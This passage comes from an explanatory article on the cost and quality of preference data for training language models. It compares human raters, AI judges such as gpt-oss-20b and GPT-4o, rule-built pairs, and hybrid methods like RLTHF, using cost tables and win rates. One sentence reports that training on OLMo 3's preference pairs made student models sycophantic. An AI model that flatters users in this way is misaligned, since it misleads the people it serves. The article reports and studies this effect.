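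The win rates come from an AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, and are less certain for summaries than for conversations. A second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with it on 84 percent of the helpfulness comparisons but only 66 percent of the summary comparisons. The instructions for judging summaries also put great weight on brevity. Students trained on AI-judged data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data, so the emphasis on brevity may explain some of their lead.

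The researchers had modelled the AI-judged conversations on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that supplied the helpfulness test, and filtered them to match its lengths. Nvidia's examples are nearly six times as long. That would have favoured the AI-judged data, but it can't be the whole story, because Anthropic's own human pairs did worse than Nvidia's on this test. (The Reddit-vote pairs did worst of all.)

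### What labels cost elsewhere

The $1.30 is an estimate based on an Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers to try to provoke harmful replies from a model, and that cost at least $60,000 for about 45,000 conversations. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern with any price from $1.00 to $1.60, but actual prices vary more than that.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports paying $1,000 for 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single answers, at $18 an hour. If each judgment took equally long, a comparison cost about 17 cents. At that price, 10,000 pairs with one rater each would cost $1,700, still several times the cost of the AI-judged data at its plateau. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a higher rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per comparison. Nvidia had three to five raters, many of them specialists, judge each pair, so its data would probably cost much more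 than $1.30 a pair to replace.

Some of the money spent on crowdworkers goes to unusable labels. For a dataset about the pronoun "they", *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay every worker but kept only some of the answers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

AI labels vary in price even more. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a GPT-5.2 label cost 0.1 cents. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a cost per example of at most 0.25 cents for a self-hosted model and 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro. Three crowdworkers together cost 41 pence per example in the same study. These tasks are simpler than comparing two chatbot answers, but they show that an expensive AI judge can eliminate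 most of the savings over human labels.

### What a developer saves by dropping the judge

Banerjee and colleagues don't test rule-constructed data, because a judge chose the preferred response in every pair of the cheap data they call synthetic. However, they list generation and judging costs separately, so one can estimate what a rule would save.

| | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
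| Generating the answers | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging them | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Pairs in the final dataset | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Price per pair with the judge | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Price per pair without it (calculated) | $0.00015 | $0.00012 |

The last row is calculated from the paper's figures, and nobody in the study built such pairs. It assumes that the same generator writes both answers, for instance under opposite instructions, and that filtering removes the same share of them. On those assumptions, the price of one human-judged helpfulness pair would buy about 8,800 constructed ones. Under a size rule, a larger model writes the chosen answers, which costs more. But even if Qwen3-32B had written all the text at the prices the paper uses, the helpfulness pairs would have cost less than a tenth of a cent each.

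The judge accounts for almost 99 percent of the helpfulness cost, mainly because it voted 32 times on every pair and wrote out its reasoning each time. A single vote per pair would have cost about $33 for the whole dataset. It would have changed about 8 percent of the labels, since the average vote matched the majority 91.9 percent of the time. At this scale, price is a poor reason to prefer a rule to a cheap judge voting once, because the difference is around $33 per 100,000 pairs, or less than two hours of a crowdworker's time at $18 an hour.

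Cost is a better reason to use a rule when the judge is a leading commercial model. Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 at about $10,000, or 3.7 cents for each of its 271,000 prompts. Their size rule removed that cost, and using small models cut the computation for generating the data to about 6 percent of the original. The model trained on the resulting data did as well on average as the one trained on Tülu 3's own data.

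### Work that isn't in the price

These figures exclude the cost of designing a rule, writing a checker and auditing the results. That cost doesn't grow with the number of pairs, so it matters most for small datasets. If the work took $5,000 of staff time, it would add 5 cents per pair to a dataset of 100,000 pairs, about five times what Banerjee and colleagues paid for 32 votes. For ten million pairs, it would add 0.05 cents per pair.

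A rule based on model size takes a minute to write, but *Olmo 3* describes a great deal of work to build a dataset with it. The developers tested how pairs from each subject affected the student and found, for example, that adding more coding prompts made it worse at coding. They built nine candidate mixtures of prompts by hand and compared them with a random one. They also tested dataset sizes and length limits, and capped the share of WildChat prompts at 35 percent. A footnote implies that they set this cap after reading WildChat prompts for a month.

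The experiments needed to choose a dataset can also cost more than the dataset. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU hours for all their experiments, and their two AI-judged datasets cost $3,193 in total. The computing therefore cost more than the data if the price of a GPU hour was above about 33 cents.

Auditing may be the largest of these costs for a source rule. Reading OLMo 3's pairs did not reveal that training on them would cause sycophancy, and Blank and colleagues traced it only by training separate students on each kind of pair. Human-judged and AI-judged data also need audits, but a rater or judge may reject a bad answer, whereas a source rule does not filter out any answers.

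### Behaviour that a rule can reach

A rule can teach only what a developer can put into a program, an instruction or a choice of models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) argues that simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences. For example, a program can count the words in a letter of condolence but can't assess its tact. Opposite instructions cover more preferences, because a developer can ask for a tactful letter and a tactless one, as long as the generator can distinguish the two. A rule that prefers the larger model's response works for every prompt, but the developer doesn't control which differences between the two models it teaches.

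Judges have gaps too, sometimes in areas where programs do well. Liu and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, which includes a section on following precise instructions. Most of the earlier models scored between 37 and 49 on that section but at least 88 on safety. A constraint checker could settle many of the precise-instruction cases.

Human raters can judge the widest range of behaviour, but they have to understand the answers. For advanced science or long programs, only a few specialists can do this, and they are expensive.

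### Subjects and languages

None of the labelling methods can make up for prompts missing from the dataset. For example, only 2.5 percent of OLMo 3's preference prompts come from its multilingual source. Generating the prompts with a model doesn't guarantee variety. Banerjee and colleagues gave their generator a random persona for each conversation, but it often repeated a few stock phrases. Their filters for repetition, length and other faults removed about half of its output.

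A list of subjects can spread the prompts more evenly. *TaP* took its list from China's official catalogue of undergraduate degrees and kept 724 subjects. For each one, GPT-4 generated types of question and then wrote prompts in Chinese. Further checks caught prompts that lacked necessary information, such as a request to summarize a missing article, and prompts that asked for something a language model can't do.

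For each prompt, 65 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters wrote an answer. Comparing every pair would have taken 2,080 comparisons per prompt. The researchers instead sorted the answers into five groups by meaning and kept one from each, always including GPT-4's own. GPT-4 then compared the remaining answers in both orders and scored them for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness.

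Generating prompts from a degree catalogue produced 261,874 preference pairs on 27,715 prompts. A human-ranked Chinese dataset that the paper uses for comparison has 3,725 prompts. When DeepSeek-V2 wrote the prompts instead of GPT-4, the share in each of 12 broad disciplines hardly changed, so the catalogue seems to determine the mix of subjects. Models trained on this data did better than models trained on an open dataset 180 times larger. The wide range of subjects may not be the main reason, since every prompt also came with an answer from GPT-4. The catalogue also leaves out much of what people ask chatbots, such as how to handle a quarrel with a neighbour.

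The pairs in *TaP* are AI-judged, but a developer could give the same prompts to a large and a small model and always prefer the larger model's response. That would cover the same subjects, though the rule would be reliable only if the larger model is also better in Chinese. Rules that use a program to check responses can also fail in a new language. For example, a program that counts words by splitting text at spaces would count most Chinese sentences as a single word, because written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

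### Whose preferences the data record

Covering more people adds a cost that covering more subjects does not, because several people have to judge the same answers to show how they differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes this approach for Community Alignment, the dataset in which one model wrote the answers to reflect different values. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choices in 44 percent of comparisons. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including Hindi, Portuguese, Italian and French.

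At $1.30 per judgment, ten ratings for each of those prompts would cost about $33,600. For the same money, Banerjee and colleagues' judge could label more than three million helpfulness pairs, but all the labels would come from one model. A rule adds no human raters, although the developer can write several rules for groups with different values.

*PLURAL* (2026) describes a newer dataset of values from several countries and criticizes PRISM, an earlier one, for leaning heavily towards the West. *PLURAL* has 18,096 examples for India and 18,157 for Brazil. Community Alignment has more (53,988 and 32,648), even counting only raters from those countries and prompts that users wrote themselves. The number of examples per country is still a coarse measure of coverage, because tens of thousands of examples from India can come from similar people.

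### Sending selected pairs to people

If a judge gets most pairs right, people need to look only at the others, but those are hard to find. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o label every pair, trains a reward model on the labels, and then measures how much higher the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice than the other answer. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. A strongly negative gap means that the label contradicts the pattern, and it is reversed without human review. People label the pairs whose gaps fall just short of the point of reversal, where mistakes are common but the reward model is less sure.

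The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and the AI labels that appear most reliable. After a few rounds on a quarter of the dataset, the final reward model labels all the pairs. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, this raised accuracy on test pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7 percent to 91.8 percent, with human labels for 6 percent of the data. On a set of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 89.6 percent, with human labels for 7 percent of the data.

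These accuracies are surprisingly high for HH-RLHF. The rate at which crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers suggests that about a quarter of the crowdworkers' labels are wrong. If so, no method should match more than about 75 percent of them. Either that estimate of the error rate is too high or the test used cleaner labels.

Xu and colleagues also trained students with DPO on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each student with the SFT model it started from.

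| Who labelled the pairs | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs going to people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with selected pairs going to people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs to send to human annotators helped much more than sending the same number at random. Xu and colleagues think their method beat full human labelling because it leaves out many noisy human labels. Its lead is only about two points, but at Banerjee and colleagues' prices, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $8,800, plus the cost of training the reward models, compared with $130,000 for human labelling alone.

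Liu and colleagues combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs, many with AI labels, and kept 26 million for training reward models. Human raters checked a small part, and judge models labelled more, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their prompts. In later rounds, reward models picked out the pairs that still needed review by a judge model.

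In a one-round test, filtering new pairs with judge models alone improved the resulting reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to their result. The gain from human checking depended on what the raters could consult. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, those who also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain added 1.1, and those who could also use search engines and other language models added 3.2. Quick human checks therefore helped little more than AI judges alone, and the checks that helped more must have taken longer and cost more.

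In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) weight each preference pair by how confident a weak model is about which response is better. With 20 percent of the human labels, their method produced a better model than ordinary DPO did with all of them. Part of that advantage may come from the weighting, which ordinary DPO lacks.

Hybrids that send people only the cases the model is least confident about have cut labelling costs by 50 to 96 percent, according to the survey of earlier work in *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026). But people who see a model's label tend to defer to it, and they become more confident without working any faster. Hiding the AI label until the rater has decided would avoid this. *Double Triangle Annotation* instead shows raters two conflicting model outputs, so that they can't simply accept one suggestion.

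Xu and colleagues' method for finding wrong labels would probably fail on labels from a size rule. It detects a wrong label when their reward model can't fit it to the general pattern. A reward model trained on size-rule labels can fit all of them, including the wrong ones, by learning to recognise the larger model's writing, so few errors would stand out. A developer would need an independent judge, such as GPT-4o, whose labels differed from the size rule's on about one pair in five in Geng and colleagues' data. People could then decide those pairs.

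### Why one mixture failed and another worked

Banerjee and colleagues also split a single $13,000 budget between human and AI-judged pairs, spending 95 to 99 percent of it on the human ones. AI-judged pairs are so cheap that they still outnumbered the human ones on helpfulness, where the 99 percent split bought 9,900 human pairs and about 12,700 AI-judged ones.

For nearly every student and task, mixing human and AI-judged data did worse than using the better of the two alone, and sometimes worse than using either. Llama's win rate on summarization was between 52 and 56 percent with every split, compared with 59 percent for human data alone and 72 percent for AI-judged data alone. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that each source dilutes the other, and advise developers to use only one.

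OLMo 3 reports the opposite result. Combining size-ordered and GPT-judged pairs beat using either kind alone by about 3 points, mostly because of one benchmark. The two results don't contradict each other, because the mixtures differ in almost every respect.

| | Banerjee and colleagues | *Olmo 3* |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Human-judged and AI-judged | Rule-constructed and AI-judged |
| Who wrote the answers | An 8B model for the AI-judged pairs, various people or models for the human-judged ones | Language models for both |
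| Student before training | Base model | Already through SFT |
| Use of the mixture | SFT, then DPO | DPO only |
| How the developers set the proportions | Fixed shares of a budget | By experiment |
| Measure of success | One win rate per task | Average of nine benchmarks |

The choice of measure may explain much of the difference. OLMo 3's size-ordered pairs were better for mathematics and its judged pairs were better for following instructions, so a student that learned from both could score higher on an average over many benchmarks. A single win rate is less able to capture different gains from two sources.

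SFT may matter as well. Banerjee and colleagues trained their student models to imitate chosen answers from two sources with different styles. For summarization, the sources were Tülu 3 and an OpenAI dataset in which OpenAI's own models had written most of the summaries. Students trained on the mixture wrote summaries averaging 37 tokens, shorter than those from students trained on either source alone. OLMo 3's student already had a consistent style before it saw any pairs, and DPO trained it only on the contrast within each pair.

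Neither study tested these explanations. OLMo 3's mixture contained no newly collected human labels, so its success is weak evidence about combining human and model labels. *RLTHF* is more relevant because it combined labels from people and GPT-4o, and the combination beat either source alone. Both labelled pairs from the same collection of answers, so adding human labels didn't introduce a second style of writing.
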